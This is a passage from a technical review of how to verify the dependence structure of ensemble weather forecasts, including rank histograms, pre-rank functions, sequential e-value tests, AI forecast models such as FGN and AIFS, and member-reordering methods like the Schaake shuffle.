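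Dirkson and Buehner warn that weather centres rely heavily on rank histograms and on a related check, which compares the ensemble's spread with its average error and can fail in the same way. Tuning an ensemble to pass these checks can make its forecasts worse. They propose checking instead whether the members and the truth have the same overall mean and variance, and whether the members correlate with each other as strongly as they do with the truth. The variance check is enough to detect the overreacting forecaster, because the members have an overall variance of 6 and the truth has 2.

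Another remedy is to draw separate histograms for different kinds of forecast. The overreacting forecaster's warm and cold forecasts would give histograms with opposite slopes. One has to sort the cases by what the forecaster predicted rather than by what happened, because on days that turned out unusually warm, the observations tend to have high ranks even if the forecaster is perfect.

The climatological forecaster passes that test too, because its forecast never changes and is correct on average. Since calibration alone doesn't reward more informative forecasts, Gneiting and colleagues recommend choosing the calibrated forecaster with the *sharpest* forecasts, meaning the most concentrated distributions.

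### Ranking vectors

*Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* also showed that the histogram for every single outcome can be flat even when the covariances are wrong. In that case, the histogram of a combination of outcomes may not be flat. Ranking whole vectors requires a *pre-rank function*, which turns each vector into one number. One applies it to the observation and to every ensemble member, then finds the rank of the observation's number, breaking ties at random.

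Allen, Ziegel and Ginsbourger (2023), in *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts*, point out that almost any function can be used to rank the observation among the ensemble members if it treats them all alike. If the observation and the members are exchangeable, the histogram is flat for every such function. A histogram that is clearly not flat is therefore evidence against the forecast, but a flat one suggests only that the forecast is calibrated for the feature that the function measures.

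Let there be $m$ vectors, namely $m-1$ members and the observation, each with $d$ outcomes. Write $r_k$ for the rank of a vector's $k$-th value among the $m$ values of that outcome. The main pre-rank functions are:

- **Multivariate rank:** count the vectors, including the vector itself, that are no larger than it in any outcome.
- **Average rank:** take the mean of $r_1,\dots,r_d$.
- **Band depth:** take the mean of $(m-r_k)(r_k-1)$ over the outcomes. Each term is the number of pairs of other vectors that have the value between them, so central vectors get high numbers and outlying ones low numbers.
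- **Minimum spanning tree:** leave the vector out, connect all the others by the shortest possible network of straight lines, and measure its length. Removing an outlier shortens the network most, so outliers get low numbers.
- **Energy-score rank:** compute the energy score the ensemble would get if this vector were the observation. Only the mean distance to the members matters, since the other term is the same for every vector.
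- **Location and scale:** take the mean of the vector's own $d$ values, or their variance around that mean.
- **Dependence:** compare values that are $h$ places apart,

$$\rho_{\text{dep}}(x;h)=-\frac{1}{s_x^2}\cdot\frac{1}{2(d-h)}\sum_{j=1}^{d-h}(x_j-x_{j+h})^2,$$

where $s_x^2$ is the variance used for scale. The number is high if values $h$ places apart are similar.

*Assessing the Calibration of High-Dimensional Ensemble Forecasts Using Rank Histograms* (Thorarinsdottir, Scheuerer and Heinz, 2013) introduced the average rank and the band depth. Allen and colleagues proposed the location, scale and dependence functions because the older functions often give similar histograms for opposite errors. For forecasts given as full distributions, *Copula Calibration* (Ziegel and Gneiting, 2013) introduced a counterpart of the multivariate rank that uses the forecast's joint distribution function.

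A small example shows how much the choice matters. Four ensemble members forecast the temperatures in two towns, and each member's two temperatures differ by at most 3 °C. The observed temperatures are −1 °C in Town 1 and 7 °C in Town 2.

| | Temperatures | Average rank | Band depth | Scale | Tree length without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | −3, −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 16.2 |
| Member B | 0, 1 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 0.25 | 19.5 |
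| Member C | 4, 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 17.0 |
| Member D | 6, 9 | 5 | 0 | 2.25 | 14.4 |
| Observation | −1, 7 | 3 | 3 | 16 | 14.0 |
| **Observation's final rank** | | **3 of 5** | **3 of 5** | **5 of 5** | **1 of 5** |

By average rank the observation is in the exact middle, because Town 1 was rather cold, Town 2 was rather warm, and the two cancel. By scale it is the most extreme of the five, since no member had a gap anywhere near 8 degrees. The spanning tree also marks it as the outlier. If such gaps kept occurring, the scale histogram would pile up at the highest rank while the average-rank histogram showed nothing unusual at the edges. (The dependence function is useless here. With only two outcomes it always equals −2.)

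### What a wrong correlation does to each histogram

It isn't obvious why the average rank should react to correlations at all. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues explain it with an extreme case, in which the observed values are all equal and the members' values are independent. A member's average rank then has a variance of about

$$\frac{m^2-1}{12d},$$

because high and low ranks in different outcomes cancel. The observation's ranks tend to be all high or all low together, which adds $(m-1)^2(d-1)/(12d)$ to the variance. With 19 members and 5 outcomes, the standard deviation is 2.6 for a member and 5.5 for the observation. The observation therefore comes first or last too often, and the histogram is U-shaped, just as if the ensemble were too narrow.

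The next table combines the results of Thorarinsdottir and colleagues and Allen and colleagues with what follows from the definitions.

| Pre-rank function | Forecast correlation too weak | Forecast correlation too strong | What it misses or confuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multivariate rank | Too many high ranks | Too few high ranks | Most errors, if there are many outcomes |
| Average rank | U-shape | Dome | Opposite biases that cancel; confuses correlation with spread |
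| Band depth | U-shape or too many low ranks | Dome | Direction of a bias; confuses bias with narrow spread |
| Spanning tree | Too many high ranks | Too many low ranks | Direction of a bias; some long-range errors |
| Energy-score rank | Too many high ranks | Too many high ranks | Type of error |
| Location | U-shape | Dome | Opposite biases that cancel; confuses correlation with spread |
| Scale | Too many low ranks | Too many high ranks | Equal bias in all outcomes; confuses correlation with spread |
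| Dependence | Too many high ranks | Too many low ranks | Equal bias, wrong scale, dependence at other distances |

The energy-score rank behaved oddly in the simulations of Allen and colleagues because each member was compared with an ensemble that included itself, at distance zero, while the observation was not in the ensemble. They suggest counting the observation as an extra member, which would make the rank behave more like the band depth.

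Thorarinsdottir and colleagues tested four of these functions on simulated time series with 5 steps, using forecasts with 19 members. The correlation between steps $i$ and $j$ was $\exp(-|i-j|/\tau)$, with $\tau=3$ for the observations and 2 or 4 for the forecasts. Every marginal was correct, but the forecast correlation between neighbouring steps was 0.61 or 0.78 instead of 0.72. With 10,000 cases, the error was visible in all four histograms, most clearly in the one for the spanning tree. When the forecast correlation was too weak, the variance of the observation's final rank was 37 for both the average rank and the band depth, compared with 33 for a flat histogram. A rough calculation from these variances suggests that an 80% chance of detecting the error would require about 500 independent cases.

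They then took 15 time steps and kept $\tau=3$ for the forecasts, but gave the observations a different pattern of correlation:

- When the true correlation oscillated around the forecast one, the errors averaged out and the average-rank histogram was flat. The spanning tree detected the error very well.
- When the true correlation was much stronger at long lags, the average rank gave the clearest signal and the spanning-tree histogram was almost flat.
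- When the true correlation fell to zero at five steps, the forecasts were too weakly correlated at short lags and too strongly at long ones. The average-rank histogram was slightly domed and the band-depth histogram slightly U-shaped.

The average rank thus seems to be sensitive mainly to long lags, and the other two to short ones. An evaluator who looked at only one histogram could draw opposite conclusions about the same forecast, depending on which histogram they chose.

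With 15 outcomes, the multivariate rank histogram failed to detect even forecast standard deviations that were half or twice the correct value, because of ties. If the outcomes are independent, the probability that one vector is below another in all 15 is 1 in 32,768. Among 20 vectors, there is no such pair in about 99% of cases, so every vector gets a pre-rank of 1 and the observation's rank is random. The histogram therefore looks flat and contains almost no information about the forecasts. Larger ensembles didn't solve the problem.

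Real temperature forecasts for Berlin's Tegel airport gave similar results. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues used 823 days of 50-member forecasts for every sixth hour up to three days ahead, and corrected each of the 12 lead times separately. When they sampled the errors independently for each lead time, the average-rank histogram was U-shaped and the band-depth histogram had too many low ranks. Restoring the rank order of the raw ensemble improved the histograms considerably. Sampling the 12 errors jointly, using the covariances of past errors, made them nearly flat. All three versions had similar marginals.

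Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen (2017, *Verification*) later compared forecasts of 10 outcomes. A wrong standard deviation (0.85 or 1.25 instead of 1) gave the average-rank histogram the same shapes as a wrong correlation. Allen and colleagues report that the average rank is insensitive to errors in scale, but they tested smaller errors, setting the *variance* to 0.85 or 1.25. Checking the marginals first is therefore safer. If the marginals are right, a U-shaped average-rank histogram must come from the dependence.

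### Wind over central Europe

Allen and colleagues applied these methods to five-day wind forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The forecasts had 11 members and covered 1,056 grid points about 25 km apart. They treated a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a model, as the truth. They used 15 years of forecasts to correct the wind speed at each grid point separately, and tested the result on 1,045 forecasts from another five years. Correcting each point separately lost the dependence between points, so they restored it in two ways, one using the rank order of the raw ensemble and the other using the rank order of randomly chosen past observations.

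The raw forecasts were slightly too narrow at individual grid points, and their band-depth histogram was clearly not flat. After the correction, the single-point histograms were good. When the corrected forecasts kept the raw ensemble's rank order, the band-depth histogram was also much closer to flat. From these histograms alone, a reader might have concluded that the corrected wind fields were calibrated.

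The dependence histogram, which compares adjacent grid points, contradicted this. It showed that the raw forecasts severely underestimated how similar the wind is at neighbouring places. The correction left this error in place, and using the rank order of past observations only reduced it. Another pre-rank function, which measures whether the wind field varies equally in all directions, showed that the raw forecasts and those that kept the raw rank order also had too little directional structure. In simulations, only this function had detected that kind of error.

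The contrast probably arises because the band depth averages how central the wind speed is at each of the 1,056 grid points. It doesn't use the points' positions on the map, so shuffling them in the same way for every member and the observation wouldn't change the result.

### Choosing pre-rank functions

Using many functions helps little if they all measure nearly the same thing. In the raw wind forecasts, the observation's rank under the average-rank function had a correlation of 0.95 with its rank under the location function. Ranks under scale had a correlation of 0.73 with those under dependence and 0.83 with those under the share of grid points above a wind threshold. Band depth had almost no correlation with any other function, so it added information, though it missed the error in dependence.

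The dependence function also requires the outcomes to have a meaningful order or location, as hours and grid points do. For other data, Laajil, Zhalieva and colleagues (2026) propose using the forecast's *principal components*, the directions in which its scenarios vary most, in *Calibrated Multivariate Distributional Regression with Pre-Rank Regularization*. Suppose two outcomes with variance 1 are independent, but the forecast gives them a correlation of 0.8. The two directions are the sum and the difference of the outcomes. After scaling, the forecast variance is 1.8 for the sum and 0.2 for the difference, while the true variance is 1 for both. The histogram is therefore a dome for the sum and a U for the difference. In their simulations, using principal components detected changes in the covariance that left the marginals intact and that other functions missed.

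The method needs many samples. Directions found from a few members are partly the directions in which those members happen to be spread out, so the observation will look too central even under a perfect forecast.

Laajil and colleagues also use pre-ranks in training. Their regression models predict a joint distribution for several quantities. To the usual loss, a proper score, they add a penalty for the distance between the pre-rank histogram and a flat one, smoothed so that the models can be trained by gradient descent. On 18 real data sets, the penalty substantially improved calibration for the chosen pre-rank functions without making the predictions less accurate. Because training directly flattens the histogram for those functions, a flat result on the same function is weaker evidence about the rest of the model's predicted dependence.

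### Testing calibration while forecasts arrive

Chance makes every histogram somewhat uneven. Standard tests of flatness require the evaluator to fix the number of cases beforehand, because testing again after each new forecast and stopping at the first significant result produces too many false alarms. Allen and colleagues avoid this problem with *e-values*. An e-value is a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true, so a large e-value is evidence against the hypothesis.

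The method resembles betting. A sceptic starts with 1 unit of money and, before each observation, stakes all of it across the possible ranks at odds that would be fair if the ranks were uniform. With $M$ members there are $M+1$ ranks. If the sceptic stakes a share $p_A(r)$ on rank $r$, and the observation's rank turns out to be $R_t$, the money is multiplied by

$$E_t=(M+1)\,p_A(R_t).$$

If all ranks are equally likely, the expected value of $E_t$ is exactly 1, so no betting strategy gains on average. The chance that the product of the $E_t$ so far ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is then at most $\alpha$. An evaluator can therefore check after every forecast and reject calibration at the 5% level as soon as the product reaches 20.

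Suppose a four-member ensemble is too narrow, and the ranks 1 to 5 really have probabilities of 0.3, 0.15, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.3. A sceptic who splits their money across the ranks in these proportions multiplies it by 1.5 when the observation has rank 1 or 5, by 0.75 at rank 2 or 4, and by 0.5 at rank 3. The logarithm of the money grows by 0.088 per forecast on average, so it takes about 34 forecasts to multiply the money by 20. In practice, the sceptic has to estimate the probabilities from earlier ranks. Allen and colleagues used the first 100 wind forecasts only to make this estimate.

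Their forecasts ran five days ahead, so new forecasts were issued before the outcomes of earlier ones were known, which complicates the test. They split the cases into five interleaved series, multiplied the values within each series and averaged the five products. This raises the threshold from 20 to $e\ln(5)/0.05\approx87$. Testing three pre-rank functions at once triples the threshold to about 262.

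None of the three forecasting methods reached the threshold for scale. The raw ensemble soon reached it for band depth, but the two corrected versions didn't. All three reached it for dependence. The e-value rises while the forecasts are miscalibrated in a consistent way, so it can also show when a problem arose. But it uses only the ranks, so it wouldn't detect the overreacting forecaster either.

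### Small samples and related cases

A histogram needs many more cases than it has bars. The Berlin forecasts had 50 members, so 823 days were spread over 51 ranks, or about 16 per rank, with a standard deviation of 4 from chance alone. Evaluators often merge neighbouring ranks for this reason. The *reliability index*, which Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen describe, adds up the absolute differences between each bar's share of the cases and its share in a flat histogram. The index depends strongly on the number of cases and ranks. A perfectly calibrated forecast would get about 0.20 with the Berlin numbers and 0.08 with the 12 ranks and 1,045 cases of the wind study.

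The effective number of cases is often smaller than it seems, because weather persists from day to day. In *On the Effect of Correlations on Rank Histograms*, Marzban, Wang and colleagues simulated forecasts and observations from the same distribution, with a correlation of 0.7 between successive values. One histogram from 1,000 time steps sloped so clearly that a reader would have diagnosed a bias, but the slope disappeared over 20 repetitions. For real forecasts, they resample whole seasons at a time and draw the resulting range for each bar, which shows how much of the unevenness could be due to chance.

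Observation errors also distort the histogram. Thermometer noise makes the observations vary more than the true temperatures, so a good ensemble looks too narrow. If the noise is independent from place to place, it also makes temperatures at neighbouring places look less dependent than they are, so a forecast whose dependence is too weak can look correct.

No set of pre-rank functions can detect that a climatological forecast ignores current conditions. Such a forecast is an ensemble of randomly chosen past days from the same season. Its marginals and dependence are realistic because each member is weather that occurred. If the climate is stable, its histogram is flat for every function in this section. Yet it gives two towns the same chance of flooding together on a calm day as on the day before a storm, and only a proper score penalizes that.

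## Dependence across places in AI weather and ocean forecasts

AI models can produce a 15-day global weather forecast in about a minute, which makes large ensembles quick to produce. Developers train several of the leading models to minimise the CRPS at each location separately, which does not directly reward getting the dependence between places right. A set of separate models, one for each grid point and each with its own random numbers, could reach the lowest possible CRPS and still produce maps with no recognisable storms. Yet some models trained to minimise the CRPS at each location do produce realistic maps, seemingly because of their design.

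### One noise vector for the whole map

The best-studied case is FGN, a Google DeepMind model presented in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025). FGN takes the two most recent states of the atmosphere and predicts the state six hours later. Each state consists of about 87 million numbers, which give the temperature, wind, humidity and other variables at many heights on a quarter-degree grid.

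To make a random forecast, FGN draws just 32 numbers from a standard normal distribution and feeds them into the network's normalisation layers, which rescale and shift its signals. The same 32 numbers affect every point on the globe. Each ensemble member gets a new set at every time step.

A simplified version shows what this does to the dependence. Suppose the forecast for place $i$ responds linearly to the noise vector $z$:

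$$X_i=\mu_i+b_i\cdot z .$$

The standard deviation of $X_i$ is then the length of the vector $b_i$, and the correlation between two places is the cosine of the angle between $b_i$ and $b_j$. Training on the CRPS determines the lengths but not the angles. If $b_i$ and $b_j$ are equal, the two places always deviate from their means in the same direction, and if they are opposite, in opposite directions.

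Something else has to set the angles, possibly FGN's architecture. FGN applies the same weights at every point of its internal mesh, so neighbouring points with similar weather should respond to the noise in similar ways. Alet and colleagues make a related suggestion. They speculate that with so few random numbers, the easiest way for the network to get all the marginals right at once is to model how the variables depend on each other, though they acknowledge that nothing guarantees this.

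The last stage of training, in which FGN forecasts up to eight steps ahead from its own output, may also help. The temperature in one town depends on the earlier wind and temperature around it, so a poor joint forecast at one step can worsen the CRPS at later steps. But a version trained only on single steps also did well, so this isn't the whole explanation.

### FGN against GenCast

Alet and colleagues compared FGN with GenCast, an earlier Google DeepMind model, using 56-member ensemble forecasts from each for 2023. GenCast is a diffusion model, which produces a weather map by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. It is explicitly trained to model the joint distribution of the next state, so it should have had the advantage on dependence.

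| CRPS of | Average improvement of FGN over GenCast |
|---|---|
| Single locations | 6.5% |
| Averages over areas | 8.7% |
| Maxima over areas | 7.5% |
| Wind speed near the ground | 4.8% |
| Difference in geopotential between two heights | 7.8% |

The areas ranged from 120 to 3,828 km across. The last two rows test dependence between variables, because FGN predicts the two components of the wind separately and also predicts the geopotential (a measure of the height of a pressure surface) separately at each level. In these two rows, the advantage shrank from 10.4% and 15.6% at short lead times to 1–2% at long ones.

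All the scores below the first row depend on both the joint forecast and the marginals, and FGN's marginals were already better, so the table can't show how much of the 8.7% comes from better dependence. A severe failure in the dependence is unlikely, though, because ignoring the correlations between the 100 weakly correlated quantities discussed earlier raised the CRPS of their total by 17%, and the largest areas here contain far more than 100 grid points.

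FGN is also larger than GenCast and combines four separately trained networks. When Alet and colleagues removed these advantages and trained only on single steps, FGN still had the better CRPS on more than 90% of targets, by 2.7% on average. It also still generally did better than GenCast on the area scores and the derived quantities.

Tropical cyclones provide a further check, because a tracking program can follow a cyclone only if the forecast has a coherent pattern across many grid points. FGN's average track three days ahead was about as accurate as GenCast's two days ahead. FGN's shorter time steps make tracking easier, but a version of FGN with GenCast's 12-hour steps was still more accurate than GenCast from two days ahead onwards.

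### What spectra can show

Developers often judge how realistic a forecast map is by its *power spectrum*, which is the variance at each wavelength when the map is split into waves. The spectrum is equivalent to the average covariance between points at each distance, so it reflects dependence. Too little power at short wavelengths means the map is blurred, and too much means it contains spurious detail.

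The spectra of FGN's forecasts mostly match those of real weather, even 15 days ahead, but some variables have excess power at wavelengths around 100 km. Maps of humidity at high altitudes show a honeycomb pattern that follows the network's internal mesh. Alet and colleagues suspect that 32 random numbers constrain the maps slightly too much. Spectra also helped them find a defective training run whose forecasts were sometimes unstable.

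A spectrum doesn't measure where the waves are. Shifting each wave in a realistic map by a random amount destroys the fronts and storms but leaves the spectrum unchanged. A real weather map from the wrong day also has a realistic spectrum. So although an unrealistic spectrum is good evidence of a fault, a forecast with a realistic spectrum can still have the wrong dependence for the day in question.

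On finer grids, training on the CRPS alone can produce visibly noisy forecasts. Nordhagen, Haugen and colleagues (2025), in *High-Resolution Probabilistic Data-Driven Weather Modeling with a Stretched Grid*, trained a model with a resolution of 2.5 km over the Nordic countries. When the CRPS at grid points was the only loss, the model's rain maps contained a lot of small-scale noise, and its spectra had clearly too much power at scales below about 10 km.

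Adding the CRPS of the map's Fourier coefficients to the loss removed most of the noise. These coefficients describe the size and position of each wave that makes up the map. Each coefficient is a weighted sum over the whole regional map, so its distribution depends on the covariances between grid points. The loss still does not score dependence between the waves, because it treats each coefficient separately.

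The finer grid is one possible reason why the Nordic model needed the extra loss and FGN didn't. Another is the noise, because the Nordic model draws four random numbers at each of 284,000 points of its internal mesh, more than a million in all, and has to learn to turn them into coherent weather. The two models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to establish the reason. The Nordic version without the extra loss also had a shorter training schedule.

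### Training on neighbourhoods and scales

If the CRPS doesn't reward correct dependence, a model can instead be trained on a score that does. Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield (2026) tried this in *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models to scale-aware scoring*, using AIFS-CRPS, a global model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. They trained one version on a nearly fair form of the CRPS, one on the energy score of the whole global map, and one mainly on a *graph energy score*.

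The graph energy score computes an energy score around each grid point. Let $\mathcal N_n$ be the set containing point $n$ and its neighbours, here the 16 nearest. The size of a difference $d$ between two maps, as measured around $n$, is

$$\lVert d\rVert_n=\Big(\frac1{|\mathcal N_n|}\sum_{j\in\mathcal N_n}d_j^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

The score at $n$ is the fair energy score with this measure in place of the ordinary distance, and the total is the area-weighted average over all points. This would be the fair CRPS if each neighbourhood contained only the point itself, and essentially the global energy score if each contained the whole globe. Unlike rectangular patches, neighbourhoods overlap and don't need a regular grid. But as with patches, the score can miss errors in the dependence between distant places, so Lang and colleagues added the global energy score with a weight of 0.1.

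The three models were tested on eight-member forecasts for 2022. Outside the tropics, their CRPS did not differ noticeably. In the tropics, the graph version did somewhat better than the others and the global energy version somewhat worse. Verifying with the energy score or the graph energy score led to the same conclusions. These similar results don't show that the three models represent dependence equally well, because the CRPS can't measure dependence and the global energy score is only weakly sensitive to it.

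The differences were clearer in a second experiment, which compared the spectra of smaller models trained on twelve different losses. Neither the CRPS nor the global energy score did much to control small-scale variability. For the energy score, this fits Langmore's result that errors in short-range correlations barely affect the score of a long vector.

Every loss that treated different scales explicitly gave more realistic spectra. One such loss smooths each map over distances of about 800, 400, 200 and 100 km. It then subtracts each smoothed map from the next finer one, which splits the original map into five layers, from the broadest features to the finest detail, and adds up the CRPS of the layers. Smoothing averages neighbouring points, so the CRPS of a layer depends on how those points vary together.

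How the scales were weighted mattered at least as much as how they were separated. Geopotential, for example, varies much less at small scales than at large ones. Because the CRPS has the same unit as the forecast quantity, a fine-scale layer with a hundredth of the variability contributes only about a hundredth as much to the loss, so training does little to correct errors in it. Adding a loss on Fourier coefficients without weighting the scales helped less than the multi-scale losses. With weights, the spectra looked very similar to those from the multi-scale losses.

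Lang and colleagues chose the weights roughly and didn't tune them. They note that larger models and longer training might reduce the differences between losses. The operational AIFS ensemble now uses a multi-scale loss.

### Eight tide gauges

Lucas Howard and Elizabeth Barnes tested the dependence more directly in *Do AI Forecast Ensembles Sample the Correct Conditional Distribution?* (August 2026). They trained a diffusion model to forecast weekly sea level 2, 4, 8 and 12 weeks ahead at eight tide gauges on the US East Coast, from Maine to Florida. The model's input summarises recent sea level, sea temperature, wind and climate indices.

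Howard and Barnes trained the model on data from 1993 to 2018 and tested it on 184 starting dates from 2022 to 2025, with 500 members per forecast. The reference forecast was 500 draws from past sea levels at the same time of year. They report skill as $1-S/S_{\text{ref}}$, where $S$ is the model's average score and $S_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference's, so positive values mean the model did better.

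| Skill measured by | 2 and 4 weeks ahead | 8 and 12 weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| CRPS | Positive | Positive |
| Energy score | Positive | Slightly negative, not significant |
| Variogram score, order 0.5 | Negative | Negative |

The variogram score is proper, so the negative skill is evidence that something is wrong with the forecasts, even though they are better than the reference at each gauge.

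To measure what the dependence contributes, Howard and Barnes shuffled the values at each gauge separately for both the model and the reference, as Marcotte and colleagues did with the solar plants. The energy score hardly changed, and it worsened only slightly more for the model than for the reference. The variogram score got much worse, and it worsened significantly more for the model than for the reference at every lead time.

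Howard and Barnes conclude that the model has learned a dependence that differs from the climatological one but is still wrong. But the model's poor variogram score can't come from the dependence alone. The model scored worse than the reference before shuffling, and shuffling worsened its score more, so the gap must have been even larger afterwards, when the two ensembles contained no dependence and differed only in their marginals.

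A forecast's marginals can have a good CRPS and still worsen its variogram score, because that score uses only differences between places. For example, a model that predicts well whether the sea will be high along the whole coast, but adds its own errors at each gauge, can beat the reference's CRPS at every gauge and still predict the differences between gauges less well.

The worst pair was Atlantic City and the Battery in New York, whose sea levels have a correlation of 0.98. Howard and Barnes think the model makes this link too strong. With that correlation and similar variability at both gauges, the difference between the two sea levels has a standard deviation of only $\sqrt{2\times0.02}=0.2$ times that of either gauge. An error too small to matter at either gauge can be large compared with that difference. Some pairs in the south had almost no deficit, so strengthening or weakening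 all correlations by the same amount wouldn't fix the forecasts.

### More data, and the true equations

Twenty-six years of weekly data isn't much, so Howard and Barnes also used an artificial system that can supply as much data as needed. Lorenz-96 is a common toy model of the atmosphere with 40 quantities arranged in a ring:

$$\frac{dx_k}{dt}=(x_{k+1}-x_{k-2})\,x_{k-1}-x_k+8 .$$

The system is chaotic, and one unit of time corresponds to about five days of weather. Diffusion models were trained on the equivalent of 0.7 to 170 years of data. For forecasts five days ahead, more data improved both the CRPS and the variogram score, but variogram skill was significantly lower than CRPS skill for every amount of data. At ten days, CRPS skill kept growing with more data while variogram skill stayed near zero. At 15 days, both were near zero. A linear regression showed much the same pattern.

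A forecast can have higher CRPS skill than variogram skill without being at fault. Suppose the outcomes at two places are $C+e_1$ and $C+e_2$, where $C$ is predictable and $e_1$ and $e_2$ are independent noise. A perfect forecaster knows $C$ and so has positive CRPS skill. But the variogram score uses only the difference between the two outcomes, where $C$ cancels out, so the perfect forecaster's variogram skill is zero.

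We therefore need to know how large the gap would be for a good forecast. Howard and Barnes measured this five days into the forecast by running the true equations from slightly perturbed starting states. They also tested a deterministic emulator, a neural network that gives one forecast for each starting state, on similarly perturbed states.

| Ensemble | Variogram skill divided by CRPS skill |
|---|---|
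| True equations, very small perturbations | 1.02 |
| True equations, same spread as the diffusion model | 0.91 |
| Diffusion model | 0.75 |
| Deterministic emulator | 0.42–0.58 |

The true equations reach a ratio of 0.91 with the same spread, so the diffusion model's 0.75 suggests a shortfall in the joint forecast. These ratios are for five days, so they don't show how much of the larger gap at ten days is avoidable.

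The emulator may have had another disadvantage, because Howard and Barnes perturbed each of the 40 quantities independently. The true equations can turn such noise into patterns that grow naturally, but an emulator trained on undisturbed states may respond to it badly. *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2025) found that deterministic global AI models can produce skilful ensembles if the noise in their starting states is spatially correlated and has the right size. The emulator's ratio might therefore be better with other perturbations.

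### How far this applies to global models

The tide-gauge result is weak evidence about how well FGN or AIFS captures dependence. The neural network behind that result has three hidden layers and was trained on fewer than 1,400 weeks of data. FGN was trained on almost 40 years of global weather at six-hour intervals, and it applies the same weights everywhere, so patterns learned in one place can improve its forecasts in others. Sea level weeks ahead is also much less predictable than next week's weather.

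Training on the CRPS cannot explain the failure either, because Howard and Barnes used a diffusion model, which is trained to learn the joint distribution. FGN, which was trained on marginals, did better than the diffusion model GenCast. So the training objective alone does not reliably predict how well a model represents dependence.

The Lorenz-96 experiment is more general because it shows that the gap can persist with abundant data. But it used one small network design, and a larger network might learn more from the same data.

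Bonte and Vannitsem (2026), in *Multivariate phase-space interpretation of ensemble forecasts*, examined a global system directly. They compared the European Centre's operational AI ensemble with its physical ensemble, using 100 forecasts of 500 hPa geopotential from the second half of 2025. Each had 50 members, whose deviations from the ensemble mean span 49 directions in a space of 129,600 dimensions. If the ensemble represents the uncertainty well, the actual error of the ensemble mean should lie mostly within those directions. Let $e$ be the error and $p$ the part of it that does. Their measure is the ratio of the lengths,

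$$\cos\gamma=\frac{|p|}{|e|}.$$

It would be about $\sqrt{49/129{,}600}=0.02$ for completely random directions. This is too easy to beat, because a few large waves dominate both the error and the ensemble. Bonte and Vannitsem therefore also made surrogate ensembles of random maps with the same power spectra as the real members.

At long lead times, the ratio was about 0.7 for both the AI and the physical ensemble and about 0.45 for the surrogates, so the real ensembles captured about half of the squared error and the surrogates about a fifth. At the start of the forecasts, the real ensembles' ratio was 0.38, barely above the surrogates' 0.35. Both real ensembles also divided their spread among the 49 directions in roughly the same proportions as the errors.

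On this measure, the AI ensemble represents dependence about as well as the physical one. But the AI forecasts start from perturbed states that the physical system provides, so some of their dependence comes from that system. The measure mostly reflects waves several thousand kilometres long, so it reveals little about dependence between neighbouring towns. The 50 members were also too few to estimate the covariances reliably. Physical ensembles are themselves an imperfect standard. The dependence histograms of Allen and colleagues showed that one of them badly underestimated how similar the wind is at neighbouring places.

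There is also evidence of problems in larger AI models. Howard and Barnes point to *data assimilation*, which combines a short forecast with new observations to estimate the current weather. The forecast's covariances determine how an observation at one place changes the estimate elsewhere. In 2025, Slivinski and colleagues found that AI models used for data assimilation could amplify these covariances until the forecasts became unstable.

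A shuffling test requires only existing forecasts and observations, so developers could apply it to global ensembles with little extra work. They would have to use a score that is sensitive to dependence and include the shuffled forecasts as a reference to see what the marginals contribute to the score.

### Repairing dependence by reordering members

If the marginals are good and the dependence isn't, one can keep the forecast values and change which of them occur together. *Ensemble copula coupling* is the method that Schefzik and colleagues used for Berlin and Hamburg, with the ordering of the raw ensemble. If member $k$ of the raw ensemble has rank $r_{k,i}$ among the $m$ members at place $i$, and $F_i$ is the corrected marginal distribution there, the new value is

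$$\tilde x_{k,i}=F_i^{-1}\!\left(\frac{r_{k,i}}{m+1}\right).$$

The *Schaake shuffle* uses the same formula but takes the ranks from observations on past dates. In this example, the corrected values are −2, 1 and 4 °C for Town 1 and −1, 2 and 5 °C for Town 2:

| Source of the ranks | Temperatures there | Ranks | Reordered forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw member 1 | 3, 5 | 3, 3 | 4, 5 |
| Raw member 2 | −1, 0 | 1, 1 | −2, −1 |
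| Raw member 3 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 1, 2 |
| Past date 1 | 6, 2 | 3, 1 | 4, −1 |
| Past date 2 | 0, 4 | 1, 2 | −2, 2 |
| Past date 3 | 3, 7 | 2, 3 | 1, 5 |

Both methods only sort numbers, so they are fast even on large grids, and they work for AI and physical ensembles. But ensemble copula coupling can't correct the dependence if the model has learned it wrong.

The Schaake shuffle takes its dependence from past observations, which may come from conditions unlike today's. In the example with $C+e_1$ and $C+e_2$, if $C$, $e_1$ and $e_2$ have the same variance, the two places have a correlation of 0.5 over many years. Once a forecaster knows $C$, the remaining uncertainties are independent, but an ordering taken from random past dates would still correlate them. Some variants therefore choose past dates when the forecasts resembled today's, or when the observations fit today's marginals.

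Lakatos published a method in October 2026 that searches for a good ordering instead of copying one. It starts with a table of ranks from 50 past observations at each station. The algorithm picks a station at random, swaps two of its ranks, and keeps the swap if it reduces a loss on past forecasts:

$$\mathcal L(R)=\alpha\,\frac{\overline{\mathrm{ES}}(R)}{\overline{\mathrm{ES}}(R_0)}+(1-\alpha)\,\frac{\overline{\mathrm{VS}}(R)}{\overline{\mathrm{VS}}(R_0)} .$$

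$R$ is the current table, $R_0$ is the initial one, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the energy score. After 50,000 attempted swaps, the table can be used on new forecasts. An optional daily update adjusts it to recent weather.

This method beat every variant of the two older ones on energy and variogram scores at German weather stations. In a control experiment, Lakatos replaced the optimised table for wind with randomly permuted ranks, which amounts to assuming independence. The optimised table improved the variogram score by 7.60% over the random one and by 7.82% over the strongest Schaake shuffle, so on these data the best ordering from past dates was apparently no better than independence.

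A benchmark that Lakatos describes as independent did much worse, scoring 27% behind the same Schaake shuffle on the variogram score. But its formula gives the first ensemble member the lowest value at every station, the second member the second lowest, and so on. This makes the stations perfectly dependent, so the benchmark's poor score doesn't show that independence is a bad assumption here.

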